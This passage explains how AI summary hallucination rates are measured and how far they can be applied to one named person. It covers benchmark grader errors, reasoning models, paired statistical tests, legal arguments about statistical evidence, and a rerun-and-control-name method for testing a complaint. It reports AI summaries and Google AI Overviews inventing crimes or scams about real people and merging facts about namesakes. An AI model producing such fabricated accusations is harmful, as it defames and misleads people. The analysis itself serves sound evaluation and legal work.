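The gap between the models grew from 2.6 percentage points with the first HHEM to 9.5 with the later grader. If each grader had the same error rates on both models' summaries, the gap it measured was the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, the measure of a grader's accuracy used in the Rogan–Gladen correction. J can't exceed 1, so the true gap would be at least 9.5 points, and J for the first HHEM would be at most 2.6 / 9.5, or about 0.27. The assumption may not hold exactly, but the first HHEM was probably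 poor at telling summaries with invented content from clean ones.

It is unclear which version of HHEM-2.1 produced the later figures. Tamber and colleagues name the open version, while Vectara names the commercial one on its page from August 2025. The two versions have very different error rates, so anyone trying to correct the old figures would not know which rate to use.

Scores on Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark also fell when its judges changed. In December 2024, the best model on the first version, an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%, according to Google DeepMind (2024). A year later, newer and generally stronger models scored below 70% on the second version, which uses the same tasks but judges that catch more errors. A reader comparing only the top scores might conclude that models had become less faithful to their sources.

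### The published standings

The figures that Vectara and Google published when they launched their current tests are now about a year old. When Vectara launched its test in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the table, with models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM close behind. Vectara has updated the table since, and the latest update DEV.co recorded was on 11 May 2026, so a current rate is best taken from the live table and recorded with the date.

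Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) introduced the second version of FACTS Grounding in December 2025. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores, for which higher is better:

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score in the suite, which averages four tests. Three of them cover general knowledge, web search and images. On the fourth, which resembles summarising a supplied document, GPT-5 scored slightly higher. With 1,719 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 3 points if we treat the scores as independent, so the test does not clearly separate the two models. Kaggle, which Google owns, holds the private tasks and runs the tests.

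Neither set of launch results covers models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol. A company whose product now uses one of these models can't rely on the figure for an older one.

Failure rates published for GPT-5 between August and December 2025 ranged from 1.4% on Vectara's old articles to 30.4% on FACTS Grounding. Both figures could be accurate for what the testers measured.

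### Do reasoning models invent more?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Several of the best known, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, did poorly on Vectara's new leaderboard at its launch. This comparison did not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training.

Vectara's old articles allow closer comparisons, because the August 2025 table includes several related models and some models under two settings.

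| Less reasoning → more reasoning | Invention rate | Average summary length in words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 88 → 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 3.0% → 16.1% | 68 → 202 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1.5% → 2.4% | 78 → 73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → its "Thinking" version | 1.3% → 1.8% | 60 → 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 4.4% → 4.5% | 98 → 100 |
| GPT-5, minimal → high effort | 4.9% → 1.4% | 84 → 96 |

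Only the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs show a large increase in invented content. Three pairs barely differ, and GPT-5 invented less when it reasoned more. The last two rows are the best test of reasoning because each compares a model with itself, and neither shows that reasoning increases invented content.

Length may explain part of the increase for QwQ, whose summaries were three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B. If inventions occurred at the same rate per word, tripling the length would raise a 3.0% rate to about 9%, still well below QwQ's 16.1%. Length can't explain R1's rate, since its summaries were shorter than V3's.

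Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* tested whether R1's reasoning steps caused its hallucinations. The researchers gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article and told V3 to use it in a summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When they instead asked V3 to think step by step, it fell to 1.5%. So the reasoning text does not seem to cause the hallucinations, but the training that taught R1 to reason might have. Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara took that view in Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, arguing that developers who train a model for a new skill have to make sure it keeps its old ones.

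### Added background and grader bias

Vectara's explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding facts that the article does not contain. For example, R1 correctly described the programme *Weekly Idol* as South Korean, but the short text it was summarising did not mention the country.

To check this, Vectara picked 50 articles where HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people reviewed both summaries of each article.

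| | Summaries with invented content | Benign only | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Without the benign cases, the two models score almost the same. The selection of articles probably made R1 look worse than it was, since HHEM must have flagged R1 on most of them. Still, if the sample is at all representative, the large gap on the leaderboard comes mainly from additions that a tolerant tester would not count.

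HHEM's labels matched the reviewers' on 88% of the R1 summaries, which Vectara presents as a reason to prefer it to LLM judges. But flagging every R1 summary would have matched on 92%. Agreement was lower on V3, at 70%. These percentages imply that HHEM missed at least 12 of V3's 19 summaries with invented content, so V3's rate of 3.9% was probably too low.

Whether an addition is "benign" also depends on who is reading. In another example, police found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man in his late 40s. R1's summary called it a cannabis grow house. Vectara counts this as benign because it is a reasonable reading of the article. If the article had named the man, the summary would have linked him to a specific drug that the article never mentioned, and he might well have objected to it even if a tolerant grader passed it.

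LLM judges found a much smaller gap between R1 and V3 than HHEM did. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, pairs of judges using Google's FACTS method put the hallucination rate between 3.1% and 4.4% for R1 and between 2.0% and 3.0% for V3. R1's rate was about one and a half times V3's, compared with nearly four times under HHEM. The judges may have ignored benign additions. In the later check of 50 articles, an LLM judge with a simple prompt agreed with people on only 14% of the R1 summaries. Agreement rose to 78% when the judge was prompted to go through the summary sentence by sentence.

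OpenAI's o1 had a higher rate of invented content than GPT-4o when HHEM graded the summaries, but a lower rate with every pair of judges. With the judges, the two models differed by only about 0.5 percentage points, or roughly five summaries in 1,000, so neither ranking is well established.

Vectara also suggested that R1 writes many more borderline summaries than V3. The two models' median HHEM scores were close, at 0.91 and 0.93, but R1's scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.23 against V3's 0.06. The 0.06 must be wrong or come from different summaries, because if V3's mean is 0.92, as Vectara reports, and 3.9% of its scores are below 0.5, the standard deviation has to be at least 0.08.

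### Other tests of reasoning models

Vectara's second leaderboard, which uses the FaithJudge method and a wider range of tasks, ranks some models differently. On the HHEM leaderboard, a later version of R1 had a rate of 7.7%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of 9.8% for the same version of R1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3-mini also did better than GPT-4o on FaithJudge.

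HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested 37 models and concluded that reasoning models were better overall at avoiding hallucinations. However, its overall score combines factual accuracy with faithfulness to the supplied material, and only faithfulness is relevant to summaries. With reasoning, Claude 4 Opus scored higher for factual accuracy (73, compared with 64 without) but lower for faithfulness (92, compared with 96). Doubao 1.5 Pro showed the same pattern, scoring 84 for faithfulness with reasoning and 88 without. The leading models' faithfulness scores are all multiples of 4, so a 4-point gap may come from a single question.

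The evidence from 2025 suggests that some reasoning models, particularly R1 and QwQ, added more unsupported background, but it does not support a general rule that reasoning makes summaries less faithful. None of these tests covers the reasoning models of 2026, and the high rates on Vectara's new articles have not been properly explained. A tester could look for an explanation by running a current model on those articles with reasoning on and off, then having people separate the benign additions from the rest.

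### Comparing two versions on the same documents

Suppose the maker of the system in the Whitlock case releases a new version and wants to know whether it invents less. The maker has both versions summarise the same 1,000 documents, with the same prompt and grader. The old version invents content for 80 documents and the new one for 60, including 40 documents for which both do.

| | New version invents | New version is clean |
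|---|---|---|
| **Old version invents** | 40 | 40 |
| **Old version is clean** | 20 | 900 |

Both versions invented content on 40 documents and neither did on 900, so these documents don't help show which version is better. Of the other 60, only the old version invented content on 40, and only the new one did on 20. If the versions were equally good, each of these 60 failures would be equally likely to come from either version, so we would expect about 30 from each.

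McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67.

If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01).

A tester who had only the two totals might treat them as results from separate sets of documents. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.07 × 0.93 × 2 / 1,000) = 1.14 percentage points,

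where 0.07 is the average of the two rates. The difference of 2 points is 1.75 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester would conclude that the improvement could be chance.

The paired test is more sensitive because some documents are difficult for both versions. With separate samples, one version might happen to get more of the difficult documents, which widens the margin of error. When both versions summarise the same documents, this can't happen. The 95% margin of error on the 2-point improvement is about ±1.5 points with pairing and ±2.2 without it.

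Published leaderboards usually give only totals. An outsider could grade the summaries Vectara released for its old articles and count the overlap between any two models, but only Vectara can do this for its new articles.

Pairing does not remove the grader's mistakes. If the new version adds more harmless background and the grader counts it as invented, the new version will look worse, as R1 did. People should therefore read both summaries of each of the 60 documents that decide the result (120 summaries instead of 2,000), and a sample of the rest.

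Running the old version twice and comparing the results also helps show how much of the disagreement between versions comes from randomness. For example, the old version might invent content on 80 documents each time, but on somewhat different ones.

### The version that matters in a dispute

The relevant version for Whitlock's complaint is the one that wrote the summary, running inside the product her reader used. A test of the same model outside the product may leave out the maker's instructions, search tool or settings, and the product may use a different model today.

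Results for a newer version are a poor substitute for results for the old one, since updates can change the rate in either direction. On Vectara's old articles, one update roughly halved R1's rate, while another doubled V3's. If the maker tests its current system on the Whitlock article and finds no allegations, it may have fixed the problem, but the test is weak evidence of how likely the old version was to make the mistake.

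The maker's logs may be the only record of which model produced the summary, so Whitlock should ask the maker early on to keep and share the exact model version, the settings, the full instructions and the text that the system received. The reader can help by saving the summary with its date and time.

The old version may no longer be available. Anyone who has downloaded an open model such as R1 can keep running it, but only the developer can bring back a withdrawn closed model. Public test results may not help much either, because Vectara's new leaderboard omits models that Vectara believed were no longer widely used. The only Vectara rate for such a model may have been measured with the old articles and an old grader.

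If the maker kept the old version's summaries from an internal test, it can still regrade them or compare them with a new version's summaries of the same documents. But it can't find out how the old version would have responded if someone had asked it about the Whitlock article again.

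## From an average rate to one named person

Even if the maker has an accurate invention rate for the exact version that summarised the Whitlock article, that rate is an average over many summaries, nearly all of them about other people or about nobody. To apply it to Whitlock, someone would have to know how often an invention damages a person and whether her risk is close to the average.

### From inventions to damaging inventions

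A tester can estimate how often a system produces a damaging statement about someone by multiplying three shares. The figures here are made up:

- 5% of summaries contain invented content.
- In 2% of those summaries, the invention concerns a named person.
- In 5% of those cases, the invention is damaging.

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00005

That is one summary in 20,000, or 500 in ten million. A maker could use this figure to decide how much to spend on prevention, but it doesn't show whom the 500 summaries are about. They could be about 500 different people or all about the same person.

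The last two shares are hard to measure. A test of 7,700 summaries, about the size of Vectara's new set, would contain roughly eight inventions about people, with a 68% chance that none would be damaging. A tester would probably have to guess both shares. If each were really twice as high as the guess, the total would be 2,000 instead of 500.

Many of the ten million summaries are of manuals, recipes and other texts that mention nobody. If one summary in ten mentions a named person, all 500 damaging inventions fall among those one million summaries. Their rate is then one in 2,000, ten times the overall rate.

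### Uneven risk

Now take 1,000 people, each the subject of one summary. For 990 of them the chance of a damaging invention is 0.1%, and for the other ten it is 30%. The average is

(990 × 0.1% + 10 × 30%) / 1,000 = 0.4%.

Nobody in the group has the average risk of 0.4%. The 990 each have a quarter of that risk, while the ten each have 75 times that risk and together account for about three of the four damaging summaries we would expect.

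A test with one summary per person would not reveal this, because it would also find about four damaging summaries if all 1,000 people had a risk of 0.4%. With ten summaries per person, about six of the ten high-risk people would get three or more damaging summaries, which would almost never happen to anyone whose risk was 0.4%.

The gap also matters more as more people use the system. If 20 readers each ask for a summary about the same person, the chance that at least one summary contains a damaging invention is 2% for someone in the larger group and 99.9% for someone in the smaller one.

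Averages for real models can also hide large differences between summaries. In *LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025), a study of AI summaries of medical research, the model Qwen retained about as much information on the patients as a GPT model. But its scores for invented content varied widely, with some extreme outliers.

### What raises one person's risk

Sharing a name with someone else is an obvious risk. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, averaging 4.6 entries each, and showed that a language model can combine true facts about several people into one false biography. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation. A grader that checks each claim separately could miss it, because each claim has a page that supports it.

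Context can help a model tell namesakes apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if two historical records from the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five pairs of records concerned different people with identical names, and every model got all five wrong when given only the names. Given more evidence from the sources, one model, Sol, got four right and declined to decide on the fifth. Five pairs is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a system is less likely to confuse Whitlock with a namesake when it has the full article, which mentions her club and her post, than when someone searches only for her name.

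People who appear in a story beside an offender also face a higher risk, because the model only has to attach a true statement to the wrong person. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that allegedly said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) notes that the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. In it, he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so pages about him often mention a real prisoner. That might explain the alleged error, but nobody has proved the claims in the suit.

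Having little written about you may also be a risk. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that language models asked who wrote academic papers invented names more often for papers with few citations. Those models worked from memory. A model given the article should do better, but a search tool that finds only one short page about Whitlock may still guess the missing details.

Finally, the reader's question can introduce the accusation. "Was Dana Whitlock sacked for stealing?" may lead a search tool to pages about theft from clubs, and the model can then answer yes. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes one of the overviews in a Munich case against Google, which began with "Yes" and went on to say that a company was known for dubious business practices. Keene alleges that even a neutral question, about his net worth, produced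 the answer that his name "refers to a criminal".

### Changing only the name

Researchers can measure the effect of a name by changing it in a document and leaving everything else the same. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues did this with the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies. In one case they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara. The text still described him as French, but the model wrote in its summary that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

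The researchers counted how often a summary gave the nationality that the new name suggested instead of the one in the text. Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, later repeated the test with their own trained models.

| Model | All names | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Ladhak and colleagues | 12.87% | 2.83% | 13.08% | 27.10% | 3.66% |
| BART with only its last layer trained, Ladhak and colleagues | 4.55% | 0.71% | 3.04% | 11.58% | 1.03% |
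| BART, Gupta and colleagues | 5.61% | 0.84% | 7.55% | 13.41% | 0.92% |
| Flan-T5, Gupta and colleagues | 0.76% | 0.03% | 0.57% | 2.39% | 0.06% |

The rate varied widely around the average of 12.87%. It was zero for Tanzanian names in every combination and 66% for Vietnamese names in biographies of Japanese people. Training only the last layer of BART cut the average by almost two-thirds, but the ratio of the rate for Asian names to the rate for names from the Americas rose from about 10 to about 16. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a large improvement even though the relative gap between groups had grown.

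Ladhak and colleagues also asked the models to guess people's nationalities from their names alone. BART generally overrode the text most often for the countries whose names it could identify most easily, with a correlation of about 0.8. Fame does not explain the pattern, since the rates for names from outside Wikipedia were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French.

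BART dates from 2019, and the much lower rates for Flan-T5 suggest that newer models may make this error less often. But models can also add names that aren't in the article. In *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), researchers changed the names in news articles, and the models sometimes put the original name back. The models also added first names where an article gave only a surname. If an article mentioned only "Whitlock", a model might add the first name of a better-known Whitlock.

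Later tests have found few invented facts but large differences in wording. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, changed the gender in care notes for 617 older people and had four models summarise both versions. A search for 54 medical terms found 18 invented mentions in 29,616 summaries, so at most 0.06% of the summaries contained one. The summaries differed more in what they left out, which a test for invented content would miss. Google's Gemma listed one man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but mentioned only "health complications" in the version about a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

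In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly one million summaries of artificial résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. The first three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience and stayed mostly accurate whatever the name. The fourth assessed the applicant's suitability for a job, and the name sometimes made a large difference to that assessment.

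The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini score the applicants from 1 to 10. When it read the résumés themselves, the scores for the eight names differed by two points or more in 5.4% of cases. When it read only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summaries, they differed by that much in 14.0% of cases. No group consistently scored higher, so comparing group averages would not have revealed these differences. The name was also rarely the only cause of a sharp change in wording, since in 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name produced one, running the model again with the same name did too.

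Two studies of answers from memory show another way averages can mislead. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Chinese names made up 17.3% of the invented authors and 16.2% of the real ones, so the invented names roughly matched the population. *NameBERT* (2026) found a similar match in GPT-4o's wrong answers to questions about people, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied considerably with the origin of the correct name.

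These experiments show that a name can change a summary, and that the size of the effect depends on the name, the document and the model. None of them measured whether a different name makes a model more likely to add an accusation.

### Choosing a reference class

If the overall average does not describe Whitlock, the tester could use the average for a group of similar cases, called a reference class. But she belongs to many groups with different rates. Suppose the maker's tests found the following:

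| Group of summaries | Number tested | With an invented accusation |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 10,000 | 5 (0.05%) |
| Summaries of local news | 500 | 3 (0.6%) |
| Summaries of local reports on a resignation and a review of accounts | 30 | 2 (7%) |
| Summaries of the Whitlock article | 0 | unknown |

The maker could quote 0.05% and Whitlock's lawyer could quote 7%, and both would be correct. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The logician John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. An Englishman with consumption belongs to both groups, and the two rates lead to opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

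Hans Reichenbach's answer, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), was to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But narrow classes contain few cases. With two accusations in 30 summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. The class that matches Whitlock's case exactly has no data.

In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng compares choosing a reference class to deciding how many factors to include in a statistical model. A model with too few factors misses real differences, and one with too many treats chance variation as a pattern. Statisticians have standard measures for balancing these two errors. Cheng adds that a court only has to choose between the classes that the two sides propose, not find the best class of all.

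This would help Whitlock if local reports of resignations predict invented accusations better than the broader groups do. But to show that, she would need the results for each document, which probably only the maker has.

Cheng's main example is Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught at a New York airport with about 427 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total he had smuggled. The trial judge estimated that total partly from the amounts that other Nigerian smugglers had carried through the same airport. The appeals court wanted evidence specific to Shonubi, so it rejected the estimate.

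### The bus cases

That objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the reference class. The best-known example is *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked vehicle at night in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but Rapid Transit was the only company licensed to run a route on that street. The state's highest court accepted that the odds might favour her and still ruled against her.

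Philosophers usually discuss a simpler version in which one company owns 80% of the buses in a town. Most people feel that this share is not enough to hold the company liable for an accident, although they might accept the word of a witness who is right only 80% of the time. Philosophers disagree about whether that feeling is justified.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that evidence needs a suitable causal connection to the fact it is used to prove. A witness reports a blue bus because a blue bus was there, but the company's share of the buses has no such connection to the accident. On this view, a saved copy of the Whitlock summary is good evidence because the system's output produced it, while the 2% rate comes from other summaries.

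In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher focus instead on whether evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the facts had been different. If another company's bus had caused the accident, a witness would probably have given a different account, but the 80% would be the same. The invention rate isn't sensitive either, since it would be 2% whether or not the system had accused Whitlock.

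They doubt that courts should give up accuracy just to have sensitive evidence, so they offer a practical reason based on incentives. Suppose most of the spectators at a stadium got in without paying. If the organisers could win a case against any spectator on that basis alone, nobody would have a legal incentive to buy a ticket.

This argument applies only partly to AI summaries. Liability based on a system's invention rate would give its maker a reason to lower that rate by improving the system. But people could also win a case without showing that the system had ever written anything false about them, and the maker would gain little by correcting one person's summary.

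There is a serious case for using averages. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer argues that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalisations. We trust a witness because people with good eyesight and no reason to lie are usually right. Ignoring statistics can also lead to more wrong verdicts. If the 80% company causes 80 of 100 accidents with unidentified buses, a court that always holds it liable is right 80 times, while one that never does is right 20 times. But always holding the company liable makes it pay for all 100 accidents while its competitors pay for none.

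In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman could not identify which company had made the DES, a drug, that her mother took during pregnancy. The California Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from makers of DES in proportion to their market shares. Whitlock usually wouldn't need this rule, since her reader knows which product generated the summary.

David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin distinguish framework evidence from diagnostic evidence in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (2014). Framework evidence describes a general pattern, such as the conditions in which witnesses often make mistakes. Diagnostic evidence concerns whether a particular case fits the pattern, such as whether a particular witness was mistaken. An expert may be able to give reliable framework evidence without being able to give reliable diagnostic evidence.

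An invention rate is framework evidence. Diagnostic evidence is often hard to get in medicine, because a doctor may be unable to tell which of several causes produced a patient's cancer. It is usually easy to get for a summary, because a reader can compare the summary with the article. If both survive, there is little reason to estimate from an average whether the summary contains an invention.

### "Most answers are accurate"

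Companies that make AI summaries sometimes answer complaints by citing the average. After the Munich ruling, Google told The Decoder that it works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". Whether this is true depends partly on whether one counts individual claims or whole overviews. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported almost 90% of claims, yet 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims can be true, so neither figure disproves Google's statement.

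If Google is right, someone who picks an overview at random and knows nothing else about it should expect it to be accurate. But Whitlock did not pick her summary at random, because she complained about it on the basis of its contents.

The maker can't work out from the invention rate alone what share of complaints are justified, because that share also depends on who complains. Of the ten million summaries in the first example, 500 contain a damaging invention. Suppose that 250 of these lead to a complaint and that another 50 people complain about summaries that match their sources. Then 250 of the 300 complaints, or 83%, are justified, even though 99.995% of all summaries contain no damaging invention. If 5,000 people instead of 50 complained about summaries that match their sources, only about 5% of complaints would be justified.

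The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleged that a Google AI summary falsely said he had convictions for sexual assault and other offences. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that he has ended his defamation suit against Google, and *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) adds that he had sought $1.5 million. Court records could show whether he had such convictions, but the accuracy of millions of other overviews could not.

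### "The system often invents things"

Inferring harm in one case from a high rate is just as weak. If 58% of a system's summaries contained invented content and the other two shares in the first calculation stayed the same, still only about one summary in 1,700 would contain a damaging invention about a person. Most of the errors would be about sports results, dates and similar details.

A high rate also can't show that the system wrote anything about Whitlock, or that anyone read it. Whether the maker was at fault and what damage she suffered are separate questions. If she has a 58% rate but no copy of the summary and no witness who saw it, she is in much the same position as Betty Smith, who could not identify the bus.

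### When a rate does help

A rate becomes useful when the maker denies that its system could have produced the text. Suppose Whitlock has only a screenshot, and the maker says that someone forged it. Suppose also that one million readers ask for summaries of similar articles, and the system invents an accusation in one summary per 1,000, or 1,000 summaries in total. If one in ten of the readers who see these accusations takes a screenshot, there are 100 genuine screenshots. If ten other people each forge one, 100 of the 110 screenshots, or 91%, are genuine.

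If the system invents an accusation only once in a million summaries, we would expect 0.1 genuine screenshots and the same ten forgeries, so only about 1% would be genuine. The rate affects the answer so much here because the dispute is about whether the system produced the output. The relevant rate is how often the system invents accusations in summaries of similar articles. A rate based mostly on wrong dates and harmless background details would be weak evidence that the system invents crimes.

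If the maker tests 3,000 similar articles and finds no invented accusations, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, which is high enough that the screenshot in this example would probably be genuine. A single invented accusation in the maker's own tests would disprove a claim that the system never invents accusations. If the maker kept logs, they would be better evidence than any of these estimates, because they could show what the system wrote.

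## Testing what a system says about the named person

The narrowest reference class in the Whitlock case, summaries of the article about her, has no data only because nobody has collected any. Anyone with access to the product can give it the same article and the same request many times, count how often the accusation returns, and then repeat the test with other names. A full test has nine steps:

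1. Save the output with the exact request, the date and time, the product and the account.
2. Save the source, including every page that an AI search tool cites.
3. Split the output into separate claims.
4. Mark each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it.
5. Check separately whether each claim is true.
6. Repeat a neutral request in fresh sessions.
7. Repeat it with matched control names.
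8. Tell the maker about the error, then run the test again.
9. Ask for the maker's logs to find out how many people saw the accusation.

### Saving the evidence

The reader should save the whole screen, including the request and any links, because a cropped screenshot of one sentence leaves out most of what a tester would want to know. It also helps to note the country and language settings, and whether the account had a memory feature or earlier chats that could have affected the answer. Emailing the file to someone else straight away provides further evidence of the date.

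In a trademark case before a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), a search engine operator argued that a complaint about an AI answer had to cover the search terms, the answer, the links beside it and the content of the linked pages. The court did not require all of this, because the claimant objected to the answers regardless of their sources. But someone who says that an answer misstates its sources will need all four.

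### Checking each claim

Suppose Whitlock has collected some documents about her resignation. The tester can then fill in a table like this one.

| Claim in the summary | In the article? | True? | Evidence on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitlock has stepped down as treasurer | Supported | Yes | The club's announcement |
| Someone has alleged that she misused club funds | Absent | Apparently not | Sworn statements from the club's chair and the accountant |
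| She stepped down after those allegations | Absent | Apparently not | The same statements, and a resignation letter that mentions a new job |
| An accountant is reviewing the books | Supported | Yes | The accountant's contract, which calls the review routine |

Comparing the summary with the article takes minutes, but checking whether its claims are true can take weeks. The second claim is the hardest to check, because Whitlock can't prove that nobody has ever accused her. At best, she can get statements from the people who would probably have heard about an accusation.

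She needs both checks because the maker could defend itself in two ways. It could say that the system only repeated its source, which she can answer by comparing the summary with the article. It could also say that the accusation was true anyway, and then only evidence that it was false can help her.

### Repeating the request

In each rerun, the tester gives the system the article and asks for a summary, as the original reader did. This request is neutral because it doesn't mention money or misconduct. Each run starts in a new session with memory switched off, so one answer can't influence the next.

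The tester should choose the number of runs in advance, keep every output and write down what counts as the accusation. The phrase "amid questions about the club's finances", for example, could be counted or not. Someone else should then grade the summaries with the names blacked out, so that they don't know which ones are about Whitlock.

Suppose the accusation appears in 12 of 40 runs, or 30%. One common formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

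[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.30, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is about 18% to 45%. Even the lower end of this wide range is far above the maker's published 2%, which counts inventions of every kind. If the maker claims that the reader's screenshot is a forgery, 12 new summaries with the same accusation are strong evidence against that.

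A few reruns can miss the problem. If it appears in 30% of answers, the system's maker has a 34% chance of finding nothing wrong after repeating the request three times.

The interval assumes the runs are independent. If the product stores an answer and displays it again, 40 identical summaries provide no more evidence than one.

### Control names

Next, the tester changes only the name in the article and repeats the request. The control names should suggest the same sex and origin as Whitlock's and not belong to anyone famous. Suppose the tester runs each of four names ten times, and none of the 40 summaries contains an accusation.

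Forty runs without an accusation don't prove that the rate for those names is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of that result is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is 7.2%, so the test rules out rates above roughly 7% with 95% confidence. A rate of 5% would still produce no accusations in 40 runs about 13% of the time, and ruling out lower rates takes many more runs.

| Runs without an accusation | Rules out rates above |
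|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 7% figure applies to the average of the four names. Each name had only ten runs, so the rate for any one of them could be as high as 26%.

Still, the gap between Whitlock and the control names is very unlikely to be chance. If the name made no difference, 12 accusations spread at random across the 80 summaries would all land in Whitlock's about once in 11,000 tests. Something connected with her name probably raises the risk. The model may be confusing her with another Whitlock, or the product may be searching the web and finding pages about someone else. The tester could explore this by changing only her first name, then only her surname.

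If summaries using the control names had contained accusations about as often as those using Whitlock's name, the article would be a more likely cause than her name. That wouldn't weaken her complaint, since the system would still have written the same false sentence about her. The control names mainly help find the cause, which the maker needs to know to fix the problem.

An AI search tool is harder to test this way, because it looks up whatever name it receives and may find nothing about an invented person. The tester would need real people in a similar position, such as other treasurers who recently left small clubs, though they will never match Whitlock exactly.

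### Notice and logs

Whitlock should then send the maker the exact sentence, the saved output, the table of claims and her evidence that the accusation is false. After the maker responds, the tester repeats the 40 runs. If the accusation no longer appears, the maker has almost certainly changed something, because if the rate were still 30%, the chance of 40 runs without an accusation would be less than one in a million. But the accusation could still appear in a few per cent of runs. The fix might also work only for that exact request, so the tester should try several other wordings.

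Reruns don't show how many people saw the accusation, so Whitlock also needs the maker's logs. If 200 people asked for a summary of the article, a rate of 30% suggests that about 60 of them saw the accusation, with a range of roughly 35 to 90. If the maker saved the outputs, they would give an exact count of the summaries that contained it. The tester should record the time of every run so the maker can exclude the test's own summaries from that count.

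### The Munich case

Two related publishers in Munich carried out much of this procedure against Google in early 2026. One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. They used their evidence to win an interim injunction on 28 May 2026 in LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26.

On 20 January, a search for Verlagshaus24 and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. A second search on 26 January produced a different text with similar accusations. To prove that these overviews had appeared, the publishers submitted emails with the overviews attached. They also had a printout of the full first page of results from a later search.

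Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to people who typed the company's name, and Google did not dispute this. A customer who wanted only to find the shop could therefore have ended up running the same search, even though adding "scam" would normally make it a leading query.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article as their first source, but it was a warning about a different company and never mentioned the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms named in the overviews, or claimed that the publishers often changed their names. The AI had apparently combined information about several companies. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with those firms. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the statement came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association.

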